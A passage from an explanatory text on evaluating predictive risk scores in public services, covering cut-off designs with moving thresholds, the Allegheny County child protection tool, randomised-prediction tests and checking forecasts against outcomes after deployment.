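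The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cut-off. At the upper cut-off, these pupils have about a 75% predicted chance of graduating, and pupils at 30% might gain much more or nothing. The estimate does not compare having the system with not having it, because pupils on both sides of the cut-off attend schools that use it. If a school moved a counsellor's time from pupils just above the cut-off to pupils just below it, the graduation rate would jump at the cut-off even if the total number of graduates stayed the same.

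Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needs individual scores. Because graduation depends so much on school and district, they argue that choosing pupils by these alone would raise graduation at least as much as using individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate, which the study did not test. An agency could forecast the results of both policies if it had estimates of how the benefit of help varies between pupils.

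### Cut-offs that move

Wisconsin trains a new model every year for every grade. An employment service with a fixed number of places would also have to move its cut-off as more or fewer high-risk clients registered. If an agency updates its model with recent outcomes, the treatment of earlier clients affects the scores of later ones. A client in March may then differ considerably from a client in June who is the same distance from the cut-off.

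Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, extend the cut-off design to this situation. For each patient, they compute the scores that person would have had, relative to the cut-off, under every earlier version of the model and threshold. Patients with similar sets of scores are comparable even if they arrived at different times. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

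1. Fit a model of outcomes given the set of scores, with separate terms for treated and untreated patients, after compressing the scores into a few variables.
2. Use it to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment.
3. Average the predictions, giving the most weight to patients whose score under the current version is close to the value of interest. The difference between the two averages is the effect at that score.

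In one simulation, a clinic could refer only 30% of patients to preventive care. It updated its threshold after every 100 patients, and the threshold rose from a predicted risk of 10% to about 18%. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 points (95% interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7.

The method has worked in simulations, where researchers controlled the data. It requires outcomes to vary smoothly with all the reconstructed scores, and the agency must have kept every version of its model and threshold. Crossing the threshold must also trigger the treatment automatically. If caseworkers can overrule the score, an analyst could treat the recommendation as the treatment, but would then estimate the effect of the recommendation rather than the effect of the programme.

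### Before and after in Allegheny County

When an agency introduces a score everywhere at once and leaves decisions to staff, evaluators often have to compare the periods before and after. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child protection staff a score from 1 to 20 when they decided which reports of neglect to investigate. A score of 18 or more normally triggered an investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule that default.

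In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compare their results with the changes they had expected. They give only the direction of each expected change, and nothing in the evaluation shows that they registered these expectations before seeing the data.

| Outcome | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated children who needed further action or whom someone soon reported again | More | More |
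| Children not investigated and not reported again within two months | More | Slightly fewer, mostly not significant |
| Share of children investigated | Little change | An earlier decline stopped |
| Differences between staff | Smaller | No significant change |
| Differences between age and race groups | Smaller | Mixed |

The size of the first result depends heavily on the method. The simple average rose from 42.9% to 46.6%. Adjusting for the kinds of families people reported gives a rise of 2.9 points. An *interrupted time series*, which extends the old trend and measures how far the new results depart from it, gives an immediate jump of 10.2 points that shrank over the following months.

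When the county introduced the score, it also lowered the age limit for automatic home visits after a report from seven to four, and gave the staff who take calls a larger role in decisions. The evaluators suspect that the change to home visits explains some missed cases among children aged four to six. Black children's share of the reports also rose from 47% to 51%. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the score's effect from the effects of these other changes, so it cannot show whether a forecast of that effect was accurate to within a few points.

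Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reduced this problem by studying only how the change for Black children differed from the change for white children. This comparison, called *difference-in-differences*, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. Before the score was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterward, the gap narrowed by 3.3 percentage points. Two of the three authors had helped to build the tool.

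The gap narrowed most among reports scoring 18 to 20, where the default applied. It shrank there by 6.0 points, or about 65%, and the share investigated rose mainly in this range. This supports an allocation model in which staff respond much more to a default than to a score. In the Colorado trial, where staff saw a score with no default, investigation rates at each level of risk hardly changed. The counties differ in other ways, but a forecaster should probably not use the same compliance rate for policies with and without a default.

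Rittenhouse and colleagues had a further comparison group for removals into foster care, because the law requires the county to investigate certain reports of abuse whatever their score. The racial gap in removals among neglect reports fell by 1.7 points relative to the gap among those abuse reports, a result significant only at the 10% level.

They also argue that children of both groups became better off. Among reports involving white children, the share that staff declined to investigate and that led to foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. For Black children, it fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. But the agency influences who enters foster care, so these figures are weak evidence about harm, and they don't show whether investigations continued to have the same effects on children.

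Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's scores when those scores were wrong, according to a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. The study examined a period when a fault produced some wrong scores. Its finding is good for children, but it suggests that staff act on information the score lacks, which makes the policy's outcomes harder to forecast.

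Results from one county may not carry over to another. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties adopted risk tools. Investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often overall, but more often among high-risk children, and the effects varied between counties. Later confirmations of maltreatment did not fall. Confirmations, like foster care placements, are partly agency decisions, but this result is still evidence against forecasting that such a tool will prevent repeated maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe earlier comparisons of algorithms with the human systems they replaced in criminal justice and lending as few and mixed. These comparisons include Stevenson and Doleac's work on sentencing scores in Virginia.

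### Testing with random predictions

An agency can also test directly whether predictions influence outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone has trained a model. Half the people get a prediction of 1 and half a prediction of 0, and a standard test checks whether their outcomes differ. If the outcome rates are α₀ and α₁, the number of people needed in each group is

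N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose high-risk clients in the running example have an LTU rate of 58.5% when caseworkers see a low prediction and 54% when they see a high one. The formula gives about 930 clients in each group. With that many, however, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, because the formula sets the expected result exactly at the threshold for significance. An 80% chance would take about 1,900.

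Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for cases where an agency can't collect data on enough people to tell the two rates apart. In their simulations, even 10,000 people per group were too few when the rates were nearly equal. The basic test also compares only overall rates, so it would miss predictions that help some people and harm as many others.

A positive result would show that the score is not a passive measurement, but it would not forecast the outcomes of a policy. Caseworkers who see random predictions may soon learn to ignore them, and the real score would give high predictions to different people. The test also means telling caseworkers that some high-risk clients are safe. Randomising who sees a genuine score, as in the trials described earlier, avoids misleading caseworkers in this way and is closer to the decision the agency faces.

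### A deployment that allows a check

An agency that wants to learn from its first deployment should publish the forecast beforehand, with its allocation model and the code to rerun it. It should also test the method on a past year in which nothing changed. When Pathak and Shi did this for Boston, actual outcomes fell inside their 95% intervals only about 70% of the time, which showed that the intervals were too narrow even without a reform.

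The agency can then replace each assumption with what happened, one at a time. Suppose 45% of the employment service's clients turn out to be high-risk instead of 40%. Caseworkers give places to only 20% of these high-risk clients, and the remaining places go to low-risk clients. The service observes an LTU rate of 42.5%.

| Calculation | LTU rate |
|---|---|
| Published forecast | 39.6% |
| Forecast with the clients who actually registered | 41.1% |
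| Forecast with those clients and the actual decisions | 41.8% |
| Observed | 42.5% |

The client mix accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.9-point total error, and the decisions account for 0.7. The remaining 0.7 points could come from changed programme effects, hidden confounding, a weaker job market or chance.

Checking forecasts and scores after deployment requires better records than most agencies keep. For each client, the service should log the score, the model version, what the caseworker saw, the place offered and whether the client took it up. It should also calculate scores for clients whose caseworkers aren't shown the scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues could compare similar reports across years only because Allegheny County had calculated scores for old reports. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had to leave out the first four months of the Allegheny tool's use, when the county did not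 produce scores for many children it had no records of.

Randomisation can help explain the part of the error that the logs don't explain. The service could, for example, run the comparison between offices suggested earlier and choose at random which offices adopt the ranking. If the offices serve separate job markets, the comparison also captures displacement. Detecting the forecast fall of 1.2 points would take more than the 26,000 clients per group calculated earlier, because clients of the same office tend to have similar outcomes.

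A lottery near the cut-off needs far fewer people. The service could draw lots among clients whose scores lie close to the cut-off, instead of giving every place by rank. If a place lowers their risk from 60% to 45%, about 175 clients with a place and 175 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Unlike an ordinary cut-off design, the lottery estimates the effect for everyone in the band and doesn't depend on fitting lines to the data. It also produces records of similar people with and without a place, which the next forecast will need for overlap. The service would sometimes pass over a client with a slightly higher score, but within a narrow band a higher score is only weak evidence of greater risk.

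LTU takes a year to observe, but the service can calculate the second and third rows of the table within months, so it will know early if caseworkers are ignoring the ranking.
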